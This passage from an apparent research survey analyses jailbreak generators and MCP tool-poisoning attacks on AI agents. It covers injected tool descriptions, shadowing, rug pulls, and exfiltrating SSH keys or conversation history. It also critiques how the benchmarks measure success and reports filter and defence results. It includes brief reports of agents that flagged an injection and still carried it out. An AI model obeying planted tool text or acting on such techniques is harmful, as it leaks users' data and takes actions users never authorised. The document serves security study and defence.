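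ReNeLLM's only feedback is the judge's verdict on the target's reply, so it works on models that reveal only their replies. But that verdict doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. ReNeLLM starts afresh with each attempt instead of building on its best candidates from one round to the next, as AutoDAN does.

The guesses were good ones for 2023. On AdvBench, with GPT-4 as judge, a single ReNeLLM prompt succeeded at these rates:

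| Model | ReNeLLM | AutoDAN, in the same tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86.9% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4 | 58.9% | 26.4% |
| Claude Instant | 90.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 2 | 69.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.2% | 14.8% |

Ding and colleagues also report rates of 95.8% to 99.8% for an "ensemble", which counts an attack as successful if at least one of six prompts works. These rates are relevant to an attacker who can retry, but they aren't comparable with single-attempt rates.

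The method needed both steps to work on the more resistant models. Rewording the request alone, by shortening or misspelling it, never succeeded more than 1.6% of the time on any model. Placing the original request inside a code-completion task worked 95.4% of the time on GPT-3.5, better than the full method, but only 14.8% on GPT-4 and 0.6% on Llama 2 7B.

Ding and colleagues suggest that the surrounding task draws the model's attention away from the request. Their evidence is thin, consisting of attention scores for a few examples, but one of their defence tests is consistent with this explanation. GPT-4 complied with more than half of the ReNeLLM prompts as a chatbot, but when used as a classifier it recognised most of them as harmful and cut the attack's success by 89.4%. It could evidently detect the harm when it had no other task. In another test, an instruction to put safety first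 and examine the prompt for harm reduced the attack's success rate to between 0% and 3.3% on five models.

Training against the attack was less reliable. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on examples that used the code-completion task. The attack's success rate with the similar table task fell from 100% to zero, but attacks that used text continuation still worked 88.1% of the time.

### Codes and ciphers

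Other generators hide a request by encoding it. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) presents CipherChat, which holds the conversation in a cipher or character code because most safety training uses ordinary language. The attack works only if the model can read the code, so GPT-4 was easier to attack than GPT-3.5. With the best English code, the average success rate was 72.1% against GPT-4 and 23.7% against GPT-3.5.

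Lv and colleagues' CodeChameleon scrambles a request, presents it as a code-completion task and includes a function that shows the model how to unscramble it. It succeeded 77.5% of the time on average across seven models. On a November 2023 version of GPT-4, it succeeded 86.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for AutoDAN.

### Replies that don't refuse and don't help

AutoDAN's results on Llama 2 7B show how much these figures depend on who does the testing. Liu and colleagues reported a 65.6% success rate on AdvBench, while Ding and colleagues measured 14.8%, though both used an LLM to judge the replies. Li and colleagues gave it a harmfulness score of 23.2%, close to the apparent minimum. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues ran Llama 2 without a system prompt, while Li and colleagues kept the default. Liu and colleagues warn that the search performs poorly when Llama 2 has a robust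 system prompt.

Defining success is a bigger problem. The simplest test looks for refusal phrases and counts any reply without them as a jailbreak, but such a reply may contain nothing an attacker could use. AutoDAN is open to this criticism because its search rewards replies that open with agreement and stops when the refusal phrases disappear. Liu and colleagues added the second check because they noticed that models sometimes gave off-topic replies instead of refusing.

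DeepInception is more likely to produce unusable answers because its prompts request fiction, and models often respond with it. In one example, Li and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, for a way to cut down a stop sign. It replied with a plan for a robotic arm with a "nanotechnology-enhanced blade". Li and colleagues present this as evidence that the attack still works on o1. The model didn't refuse, but nobody could use its plan to cut down a sign.

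Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dialogue Injection Attack* that models rarely refuse DeepInception prompts but tend to give impractical answers, which shouldn't count as successes. They therefore judged replies with two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, rather than by whether the model refused. On GPT-4o, DeepInception's success rate was 7.2% with Llama Guard 2 and 31.1% with Llama Guard 3. The two versions nearly agreed on ReNeLLM, at 47.8% and 51.7%. Judges seem to differ most on fictional answers.

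Meng and colleagues raise a different objection, that ReNeLLM's rewording changes what the attacker is asking for. They used sentence embeddings to measure how close each reworded request was in meaning to the original. The average similarity on AdvBench was 0.458, compared with 0.820 for their own rewriting method, and ReNeLLM's success rate fell when they counted only the prompts that stayed close to the original. Some of its successes may therefore be answers to a milder or vaguer request.

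This evidence is limited because Meng and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, and because misspelling or translating a word probably lowers the similarity score even when a capable chatbot still understands the word. But the objection applies to any generator that rewrites a request, since a judge that checks only whether the reply is harmful can miss that the reply no longer answers the original question.

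### Against models and filters tested in 2025 and 2026

Developers have had time to train against these methods. Meng and colleagues found that DeepInception's success rate, as measured by Llama Guard 2, fell from 21.3% on Llama 2 7B to 7.1% on the 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B. They attribute such drops to developers adding published jailbreaks to their safety training data.

Two later studies also attacked Llama 3.1 8B, and their results disagree sharply. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, merged five existing test sets into 417 distinct harmful requests and used GPT-4 as judge. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the first 50 AdvBench requests and placed the model inside a simple agent, where it wrote the final reply. GPT-5-mini judged the replies, and people verified the verdicts. The table sets both beside Meng and colleagues' AdvBench results,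 with a dash where a study gives no figure for a method:

| Method | Llama Guard 2 / 3 as judge | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-5-mini as judge, with manual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | – | 6% | 76% |
| DeepInception | 7.1% / 21.2% | 5% | 42% |
| ReNeLLM | 32.7% / 34.4% | 56% | – |
| CodeChameleon | – | 38% | 62% |
| CipherChat | – | – | 40% |

Both AutoDAN figures are for Liu and colleagues' genetic search. The gap between 6% and 76% is too wide to be chance, even with only 50 requests in the smaller study. The different requests and judges probably explain some of it, and differences in how each team ran the search might too. Neither figure is a reliable guide to how well AutoDAN works on this model until someone repeats both set-ups side by side.

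ReNeLLM was still effective on models from 2024. In tests by Xin and colleagues, its success rates were 76% on GPT-4o and 88% on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 5% and 0% for DeepInception. DeepInception uses a fixed pattern, which developers can easily train against once it is public, whereas ReNeLLM produces a different wording each time.

These models are all well behind the frontier of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. They are more useful for showing how the methods compare and how they perform when a filter is in place.

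Deployed chatbots often have filters that screen the user's prompt, the model's reply or both. In 2023 these filters did little against ReNeLLM. Ding and colleagues tested filters on 368 ReNeLLM prompts that had worked on every model. OpenAI's moderation service, which Fang and colleagues later used to measure success, flagged none of them, and a perplexity filter stopped 4.1%.

Xin and colleagues repeated the exercise with six newer filters. On Llama 3.1 8B, these shares of attacks got past both the check on the prompt and the check on the reply:

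| Method | OpenAI's moderation service | Llama Guard | o3, prompted as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 45% | 28% | 3% |
| DeepInception | 25% | 12% | 4% |
| ReNeLLM | 39% | 6% | 3% |
| CodeChameleon | 76% | 20% | 1% |

These shares cover every attempt, including those the model refused, so they are not success rates. AutoDAN's 45% consists mostly of prompts that got past the filter and then failed. CodeChameleon did best against the moderation service, presumably because scrambled text contains few of the patterns a classifier detects. The service flagged only 5% of its prompts, while the reasoning model o3 flagged 98%.

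To measure false alarms, Xin and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a question about the history of bomb technology. Prompt Guard, another of the six filters, stopped nearly every attack but also flagged every harmless request. On requests with no jailbreak attached, Llama Guard caught 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. For o3, the figures were 99% and 14%. Each o3 check took about seven seconds and cost about one cent, while a Llama Guard check took 0.03 seconds.

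Mia and colleagues found the same trade-off with defences that alter the prompt. Paraphrasing the user's prompt before the model read it was the most effective defence that still let some harmless requests through. It cut AutoDAN's success on Llama 3.1 8B from 76% to zero and stopped every DeepInception and CodeChameleon attack. But on a separate set of 250 harmless prompts, it raised the share the model fully or partly refused from 8.0% to 33.2%. With a reminder to act responsibly, that share was lower, at 22.0%, but AutoDAN still succeeded 20% of the time. Showing the model examples of refusals hardly changed how often it refused harmless prompts, and only reduced AutoDAN's success to 66%.

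## 2025: malicious instructions in tool descriptions

InjecAgent and AgentDojo put their injections in tool responses, because in 2024 an agent's developer usually wrote the tool descriptions. MCP let outsiders write the descriptions too. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) reports that one marketplace listed more than 18,000 servers about a year after MCP's release. A user who installs a server may be adding a stranger's text to the model's context in every later conversation.

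Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a post on a security blog, illustrates injection through a tool description with a harmless server for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop assistant. One of the server's tool descriptions includes a sentence asking Claude to make a joke before it calls the tool. The protocol does not distinguish that sentence from the rest of the description.

### Two disclosures in April 2025

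Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025) named the attack tool poisoning and defined it as malicious instructions in a tool description that the model reads but the user doesn't see. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, who had also worked on AgentDojo, wrote the notification. They connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. When they used the tool, the agent also read a settings file and an SSH key (a login credential) and sent both to the server.

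Cursor asked for confirmation before making the call, but its dialog showed only a short summary, and even the expanded view left out the key. Invariant Labs wrote that systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier were also susceptible, but the post describes only two experiments, both in Cursor, and reports no success rate for either.

Trail of Bits described the same weakness three weeks later and called it "line jumping", because a server can influence the model before anyone calls one of its tools. Its example was a tool description with the false claim that the user's operating system needed an extra prefix on every command. The prefix was a command that gave every account on the machine access to the user's files. Claude Desktop and the other clients in the test followed the instruction when they used tools from other servers.

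Trail of Bits also doubted that user approval would help much. Many code editors let users turn off approval for commands, and people often ask an assistant about things they don't know well, so they may not recognise a harmful command. Two days later, a follow-up, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), presented a tool description that has no effect until the user types a phrase chosen by the attacker. The model then forwards the whole conversation to the attacker. Someone who tried the tool briefly would probably notice nothing.

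The programmer Simon Willison argued that the problem arises, with or without MCP, whenever a model that can act on a user's behalf also reads text from people the user has no reason to trust.

### Three forms of tool poisoning

In the examples below, the malicious tool reports the weather, and the attacker only wants the word "marmalade" to appear where the user didn't ask for it.

The simplest form changes the arguments that the model passes to the tool itself. The weather tool has one field for the name of a city and another for notes. According to its description, the notes should always contain "marmalade", so when the user asks for a forecast, the model fills in both fields. Invariant Labs' addition tool had a similar spare text field, which the agent used to send the stolen key.

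In tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. Suppose a weather tool's description contains an instruction to put "marmalade" in the title of every calendar event. When the user asks for a dentist's appointment, the agent adds the word to the title using a calendar tool from a trusted server, even though the weather tool never runs. In Invariant Labs' second experiment, a poisoned addition tool made Cursor send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent didn't mention the change, which was visible only in the arguments of the email tool's call.

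In the third form, known as a rug pull, the server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. For example, the weather tool has an ordinary description when the user approves it on Monday, but on Friday the server returns one that contains an instruction to end every reply with "marmalade". Willison notes that a client may show the user a description at installation without flagging later changes. A client can detect the change if it stores a fingerprint of the approved text, a practice called pinning. Invariant Labs compares rug pulls to attacks on the Python Package Index, where attackers have uploaded a harmless package and altered it later. An attacker can use a rug pull to introduce either of the other forms. If it is combined with shadowing, the agent appears in the log to have used only trusted tools.

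### MCPTox

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often tool poisoning succeeds. They collected 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers and used language models to write poisoned tool descriptions to accompany them. People then checked these descriptions, which gave 1,348 test cases. In each case, the system prompt lists all of a server's real tools plus one poisoned tool, and the user makes an ordinary request.

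An attack succeeds if the agent calls one of the legitimate tools to do what the attacker wanted. If it calls the poisoned tool instead, the attack counts as a failure because it isn't stealthy, even though the agent followed the attacker's text. These calls made up 18.9% of failures. The success rate excludes replies too garbled to use.

The benchmark has three attack forms, here with harmless equivalents:

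| What the poisoned description does | Harmless equivalent | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a useful function, but diverts the agent to another tool | The user asks for the weather, and the agent first writes "marmalade" to a file | 36.7% |
| Sets a background rule that adds a call | The user creates a file, and the agent first writes "marmalade" to another | 26.7% |
| Sets a background rule that changes an argument | The user books an appointment, and the agent puts "marmalade" in its title | 46.7% |

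In the first form, the user asks for something the poisoned tool claims to do, while in the other two the request is for something a legitimate tool does. Changing one argument worked best, perhaps because the agent still makes the call the user asked for and gets only that argument wrong.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The most vulnerable models were o1-mini (72.8%), DeepSeek-R1 (70.9%) and Phi-4 (70.2%), and the least vulnerable setting was Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off (5.1%). Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Most of the unsuccessful attacks failed because the agent ignored the planted text.

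Adding stock phrases that demand attention or cancel earlier instructions raised the average success rate by only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of these phrases cut the success rate of argument-changing attacks from 47.7% to 6.4%. InjecAgent's stock sentence had a similar effect on Claude 2.

Wang and colleagues also put InjecAgent's injections, which were written for tool responses, into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning, these injections worked 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for MCPTox's own descriptions. Without reasoning, the rates were 0.0% and 14.0%.

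They suggest two reasons for the near-zero result. A response is the latest thing the model has read, while a description is one of many near the start of the context. InjecAgent's texts also make a request without specifying when it applies. That hardly matters in a response, where the obvious time to act is now, but a description needs to link the action to something the user will ask for later. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't rerun InjecAgent's texts with such a condition added. It also used a single small model. The result doesn't hold generally for text moved into descriptions, since Sakib and colleagues later found that one fixed set of injections succeeded 74.6% of the time in descriptions on Gemini-3-Flash.

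### MCP Security Bench

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks at every stage of tool use. The researchers altered 304 working tools from 25 servers to make 405 attack tools. They combined these with 65 user tasks and six attacker goals to produce 2,000 attack instances, which they ran on ten agents. The tools actually run, and for most goals a program checks the workspace afterwards, for example to see whether a phone number in a file has changed.

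| Stage | Attack | What the attacker does | Average ASR alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Name collision | Gives a tool nearly the same name as a trusted one | – |
| Planning | Preference manipulation | Praises the tool in its description | – |
| Planning | Prompt injection | Adds an instruction to the description | 20.2% |
| Calling | Out-of-scope parameter | Adds a field for information the tool doesn't need | 76.5% |
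| Response | User impersonation | Returns a message that poses as a new request from the user | 45.7% |
| Response | False error | Returns a fake error with an instruction for fixing it | 39.2% |
| Response | Tool transfer | Returns a message that sends the agent to a second malicious tool | – |
| Response | Retrieval injection | Plants an instruction in a file that a benign tool reads | 20.0% |

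A dash marks attacks that only steer the agent towards a malicious tool. Zhang and colleagues tested these in combination with other attacks. The benchmark's 12 attack types are the five attacks with figures above and seven combinations. Some combinations succeeded more often than either attack alone. For example, an injection in the description combined with user impersonation in the response succeeded 56.1% of the time.

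The 76.5% for out-of-scope parameters is less alarming than it sounds because the extra field in these tests is for the name of the language model. An agent that fills it in leaks that name, but it is also following the tool's schema. Three of the 12 attack types have this goal, so it considerably affects the overall average of 40.4%.

The retrieval injection results also need careful interpretation. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 cases per agent. Five agents never fell for the attack, but they completed only 0% to 10% of the user's tasks, so in most runs they probably never read the planted instruction.

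### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both concluded that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, as Debenedetti and colleagues had for AgentDojo. Both groups cite these models' greater skill at following instructions as a reason.

The MCPTox results partly support this. Turning on reasoning made every Qwen3 size tested more vulnerable, raising the attack success rate for the 32-billion-parameter version from 23.7% to 58.5%. Model size had no consistent effect. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest version to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%.

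Zhang and colleagues measure capability by the share of user tasks that an agent completes while under attack. These are the figures for seven of their ten agents:

| Agent | User tasks completed | ASR, all attack types | ASR, injection in description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.4% | 60.9% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 37.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.9% | 52.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.0% | 58.6% | 2.6% |
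| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 19.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1% | 30.3% | 52.5% |

Across all ten agents, the first two columns have a correlation of about 0.81, which supports the pattern. GPT-5 is the clear exception, with nearly the highest capability but a below-average attack success rate.

Part of the pattern comes from the design of the benchmark. In the out-of-scope parameter tests, the agent has no harmless version of the tool, so it can finish the user's task only by calling the malicious one. For eight of the ten agents, the task completion rate and the attack success rate are identical. A more capable agent will therefore score as more vulnerable on these tests almost by definition. With injections in descriptions alone, the correlation with capability drops to about 0.31, and ten agents are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that.

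The same overlap affects the score that Zhang and colleagues propose for weighing usefulness against security, called net resilient performance:

NRP = share of user tasks completed × (1 − ASR)

GPT-5 gets the best score, 0.843 × 0.628 = 53.0%. But multiplying two averages doesn't give the share of runs in which the agent both did its job and resisted the attack. In the out-of-scope parameter tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 92.5% of tasks and leaked the information in 92.5%, presumably in the same runs. The formula gives it 6.9%, though it probably never completed a task without leaking. AgentDojo's utility-under-attack metric avoids this problem by checking both conditions on each run.

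Later results count more heavily against the claim. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran 45 attack scenarios in July 2026 on 18 models and 12 frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents. Most of the scenarios put the attack in a tool description. They planted a secret in the agent's workspace and set up a server to receive stolen data, so that they could check what the agent had done as well as what it had written. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs, but the rate varied enormously by model:

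| Model | ASR |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 34.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer, stronger models were much harder to attack than its older ones. But Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor and more vulnerable than the much smaller Ministral. Shaikh and Montaruli infer that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into training for it. That seems the best explanation, though they couldn't observe any developer's training. Capability probably still matters among the weakest models, which may be unable to carry out an attack.

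DeepSeek-R1's low rate may be a case of this. It was among the most vulnerable models in MCPTox, which scores the call a model writes, and among the least vulnerable here, where the framework had to send the call. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well each model worked without an attack, so their figures can't show whether R1 resisted the attacks or just had trouble using the tools.

Refusals have become much more common since MCPTox. In 530 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 issued 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description. However, in four of the ten runs where attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and made the tool call anyway.

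The scenarios come from published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar ones. MCPTox, MCP Security Bench and this study all use fixed wording, whereas attacks such as ToolHijacker optimise the text of a tool description.

### Who checks a description

In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tried four tool-poisoning attacks on seven MCP clients. Of the 28 combinations, they rated 16 safe, seven partly safe and five unsafe. Cursor accounted for four of the five unsafe results. Five clients passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them, and the other two checked them only partly. Claude Desktop's approval dialog included all of a call's arguments, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones.

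Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their results don't establish that, because the clients ran different models. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of their 12 results was unsafe. In several of the safe results, the model declined to follow the description without help from the client.

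The frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study also did little to stop attacks. None of the 12 was designed to check tool descriptions, and nine had overall attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects a tool whose name duplicates another's, which happened to block 14 of the 45 scenarios. The framework could still matter for a particular model, as Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine frameworks with similar overall rates.

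It is hard to say how common poisoned descriptions are outside experiments. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them, but some of these may be false alarms. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran a simple scanner on 125 harmless descriptions, it flagged 7.2%, mostly because the descriptions included instructions to use a different tool for some jobs.

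Shaikh and Montaruli reported five weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the host should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes the most widely used of the frameworks, said its library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft said its AutoGen documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes Haystack, expects users to vet a third-party server as they would any other outside service, but agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

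## June 2025: jailbreak generators tried inside tool text

The earlier attacks on tool descriptions used plain wording, at most with a stock phrase added. Jailbreak generators produce more elaborate text, but their inventors meant it for users to type into a chatbot. In June 2025, Fang and colleagues tested both kinds of text with SafeMCP, a framework that puts either a direct injection or the output of a jailbreak method into a tool's description or response. They present the experiments as pilots, and their paper mainly argues for more research on the risks of third-party MCP services.

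The paper reports that the jailbreak methods increased attack success "by a large margin", but its main results don't support this. Averaged over eight models, direct injection succeeded in 28.1% of trials and the five jailbreak methods in 28.0%. One or two of the methods may have had a real advantage in some conditions, but errors in the tables and a questionable test of whether attacks succeeded make it hard to be sure.

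### Tasks, models and attacks

SafeMCP takes ten environments from AgentGym, a collection of simulated tasks for agents, and turns their tools into MCP services. The main test used 20 tasks from two of these environments, WebShop and TextCraft. In WebShop, the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, such as navy gym shorts with an elastic waist for less than $50. In TextCraft, it gets a list of crafting recipes and has to make an item, such as flint and steel. Fang and colleagues give no attack results for the other eight environments, which include a to-do list and a weather service.

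The agents ran on four OpenAI models (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), three of Alibaba's open Qwen models, and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama are missing because they weren't good enough at calling tools.

The experiments used six attacks in each position: direct injection, AutoDAN, DeepInception, ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and CipherChat. SafeMCP also offers prompt fusion, in which a second model hides the injected text, but the main results have no separate figures for it. In the appendix's examples, the underlying request is for a script that exploits security flaws. People use this kind of request to test chatbots, and it is unrelated to shopping or crafting.

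Suppose an agent is asked to buy shorts, and an attacker wants it to write a marmalade recipe, which is forbidden. In the description condition, the attacker's request is in the search tool's description before the agent starts searching, while in the response condition it arrives with the search results. The request may be plain, or DeepInception may have wrapped it in a story within a story. The agent can ignore the request and buy the shorts, write the recipe instead, or do both.

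### Four measures

Fang and colleagues name four measures. The attack success rate (ASR) in the main test depends on OpenAI's moderation service. The detection ratio is the share of attacks that a detector flags.

Relative accuracy loss (RAL) compares the agent's accuracy on its own tasks before and after an attack. If accuracy falls from 60% to 42%, the agent has kept 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70 of its accuracy and lost 0.30. The paper's definition, a fraction of the accuracy before and after the attack, seems to mean 0.70, although the name suggests 0.30.

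The harm rate also comes from the moderation service and is meant to measure how far an attack amplifies harm, but the paper gives no formula for it. It behaves like an average severity score on a scale of several points. It can't be a share of trials, because its values reach 3.44, and it probably isn't a count of the harm categories that the service flagged, because o1 has a harm rate of 1.00 in one condition where no attack succeeded.

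### The comparison with direct injection

These are the attack success rates from the main test, in percent, averaged over the two positions:

| Model | Direct | AutoDAN | DeepInception | ReNeLLM | CodeChameleon | CipherChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 22 | 26 | 16 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| o3-mini | 15 | 35 | 20 | 25 | 33 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 18 | 16 | 26 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26 | 27 | 50 | 38 | 36 | 51 |
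| Qwen2.5-32B | 31 | 18 | 8 | 38 | 18 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67 | 36 | 77 | 56 | 63 | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 11 | 28 | 42 | 49 | 23 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 15 |
| Average | 28 | 22 | 29 | 31 | 34 | 23 |

For direct injection, the average is

(22 + 15 + 21 + 26 + 31 + 67 + 33 + 10) / 8 = 225 / 8 = 28.1%

and for AutoDAN it is

(26 + 35 + 18 + 27 + 18 + 36 + 11 + 5) / 8 = 176 / 8 = 22.0%.

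The one method that searches for an effective prompt did worse on average than direct injection, which uses no disguise. DeepInception and CodeChameleon each did better than direct injection on four models and worse on the other four, but CodeChameleon's gains were larger. ReNeLLM did better on six models and worse on two, and it never succeeded on o1.

The claim of a large margin fits some models better than others. The five jailbreak methods averaged 40% on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 26% for direct injection, and 20% on Doubao, compared with 10%. But on Qwen2.5-32B they averaged 16%, about half the rate for direct injection. The harm rate supports the claim slightly better. It averaged 1.37 for both direct injection and AutoDAN, but about 1.6 for DeepInception and ReNeLLM.

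An attacker could also try all five methods and keep whichever works best. The best of the five beat direct injection on every model, with an average success rate of 42%. But picking the best method after seeing the scores exaggerates its advantage. If all five had a true success rate of 28% and each score came from 40 trials, the highest score would be about 8 percentage points too high by luck alone.

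### How many trials?

It is unclear whether each figure in the table above is based on 40 trials or 240. Fang and colleagues write that they applied six attacking prompts to each of 20 tasks in two positions and averaged the results over 20 × 6 × 2 = 240 trials. If they used six prompts for each method, each figure is based on 240 trials. But there are also six methods, and if the six prompts were one from each, each figure is based on only 20 × 2 = 40 trials.

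The appendix reports the two positions separately, and its figures point to the smaller number of trials or even fewer. All 24 of Doubao's figures there are whole tenths, as ten trials per position would produce. For o3-mini attacked with CodeChameleon in a tool response, the success rate of 0.67 and harm rate of 2.78 are consistent with nine trials (6/9 and 25/9). If Doubao had ten trials per position, its 10% for direct injection and 25% for ReNeLLM are two and five successes out of 20.

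The number of trials matters a great deal for sampling error. For a success rate p measured over n independent trials, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% margin is about twice that. Direct injection's 21% on GPT-4o has a margin of about 5 points with 240 trials and 13 points with 40. Most of the differences in GPT-4o's row would then be well within chance. The paper does attach a margin to each figure, such as 0.21 ± 0.02 for this one, but doesn't explain how its authors calculated it. Several of these margins are 0.00, which is too small to be sampling error at any of the sample sizes above.

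The models differ so much from one another that more trials wouldn't settle whether a method works better in general. AutoDAN's lead over direct injection on the eight models was +4, +20, −3, +1, −13, −31, −22 and −5 points. The mean is −6.1 and the standard deviation is 15.9, so the standard error is 15.9 / √8 = 5.6 and the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +7 points. For CodeChameleon, the most successful method, the same calculation gives −5 to +17. An attacker couldn't tell from these results whether either method would help against a new model.

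### Descriptions against responses

The appendix splits the attack results by position. Averaged over the eight models, the success rates were:

| Method | In the description | In the response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 14% | 32% |
| AutoDAN | 12% | 23% |
| DeepInception | 12% | 31% |
| ReNeLLM | 27% | 37% |
| CodeChameleon | 23% | 40% |
| CipherChat | 15% | 26% |

All six attacks succeeded more often in tool responses than in tool descriptions, averaging 32% compared with 17%. This difference is larger than most of the differences between methods. On o3-mini, five of the six attacks never succeeded from a description, but every one succeeded from a response, at rates between 20% and 70%.

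Wang and colleagues later suggested an explanation for InjecAgent's failure in tool descriptions that may also apply here. A jailbreak prompt is written to get an immediate answer and isn't tied to anything the user will ask for later. Fang and colleagues didn't rewrite their prompts to suit either position.

The best evidence that a jailbreak method can help comes from tool descriptions on the three Qwen models, where ReNeLLM succeeded 58%, 33% and 70% of the time, compared with 11%, 10% and 20% for direct injection. Even with only ten or twenty trials behind each figure, those gaps are unlikely to be luck. ReNeLLM had no such advantage in tool responses, where it averaged 41% on these models and direct injection averaged 46%. In descriptions on the other five models, ReNeLLM led by about 10 points on three, which could easily be luck with so few trials, tied with direct injection on o3-mini,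 and did worse on o1. ReNeLLM's advantage may therefore depend on how Qwen models read tool descriptions, though nobody has tested that.

These figures need some caution because the appendix and the main results are inconsistent for Qwen3. For the other six models, averaging the appendix's figures for the two positions gives the main table's figures. For Qwen3, the appendix's averages for the 14-billion-parameter version match the main table's figures for the 32-billion version, so at least one label is wrong. The main table's column for the 14-billion version, which has the highest success rates of all, doesn't match anything in the appendix.

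The results for o1 probably contain an error too. For direct injection in a description, the appendix gives a success rate of 0.44 and a harm rate of 0.13. Everywhere else the harm rate is at least as high as the success rate, so these two numbers may have been swapped.

The overall comparison depends somewhat on these errors. The appendix figures alone give averages of 23% for direct injection and 25% for the five jailbreak methods. If the two o1 figures were swapped, direct injection would average 21%. ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon, at 32% each, would then lead it by about 11 points. DeepInception and CipherChat would be level with it, and AutoDAN, at 17%, would still be behind. This is the most favourable case for the paper's claim, and it supports the claim for two of the five methods.

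### Harmful words and unauthorised actions

A more serious problem is that the success rate relies on a moderation service, which judges whether a piece of text is harmful. The service has no information about what the user wanted or which tools the agent called.

An injected instruction could make the agent that is shopping for shorts add a jar of marmalade to the order. The user would pay for something they didn't ask for, but the attack would count as a failure because no moderation service would flag the conversation. If the agent instead wrote a violent paragraph and then bought the right shorts, the attack would count as a success. Even a refusal could count as a success if it repeated enough of the harmful request.

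In their research agenda, Fang and colleagues write that a malicious service may try to steal information from the user's environment or take control of the agent. They give the example of a shop that hides prompts in its product descriptions to make an agent call a payment service. Their experiment would not detect these attacks, because it measures only how often text in a tool makes an agent produce forbidden content, which is a jailbreak delivered by injection.

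Other researchers check what the agent did. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a later benchmark for attacks through MCP, counts an attack as successful only if it leaves the expected trace in a sandbox, such as a new file or data sent to an outside address. It also records whether the agent finished the user's task, because a user is less likely to notice an attack if the task was completed. Microsoft's *RedCodeAgent*, which attacks coding agents and has AutoDAN among its tools, also checks the outcome. For example, an attack meant to delete a file succeeds if the file is gone.

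The moderation service may also have been less accurate on some of the six attacks than on others. CipherChat and CodeChameleon encode the request, and if an agent replied in the same code, the service might have missed a full answer to the attacker. In filter tests by Xin and colleagues, the service missed nearly all of CodeChameleon's prompts. Fang and colleagues also found it worse than Llama Guard at recognising malicious tools. The true rates for the encoded attacks could therefore be higher than reported.

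The paper also doesn't report success or harm rates without an attack, though it describes both as having increased after the attack. This is a smaller gap, since an agent buying shorts should hardly ever produce anything a moderation service would flag.

### Where the jailbreak prompts came from

AutoDAN's search needs the probability that a model will begin its reply with a chosen phrase. The developers of o1, GPT-4o and Doubao don't provide this probability, and Fang and colleagues don't explain how they obtained AutoDAN prompts for these models. They may have run the search on an open model and reused the results, or used prompts that others had published.

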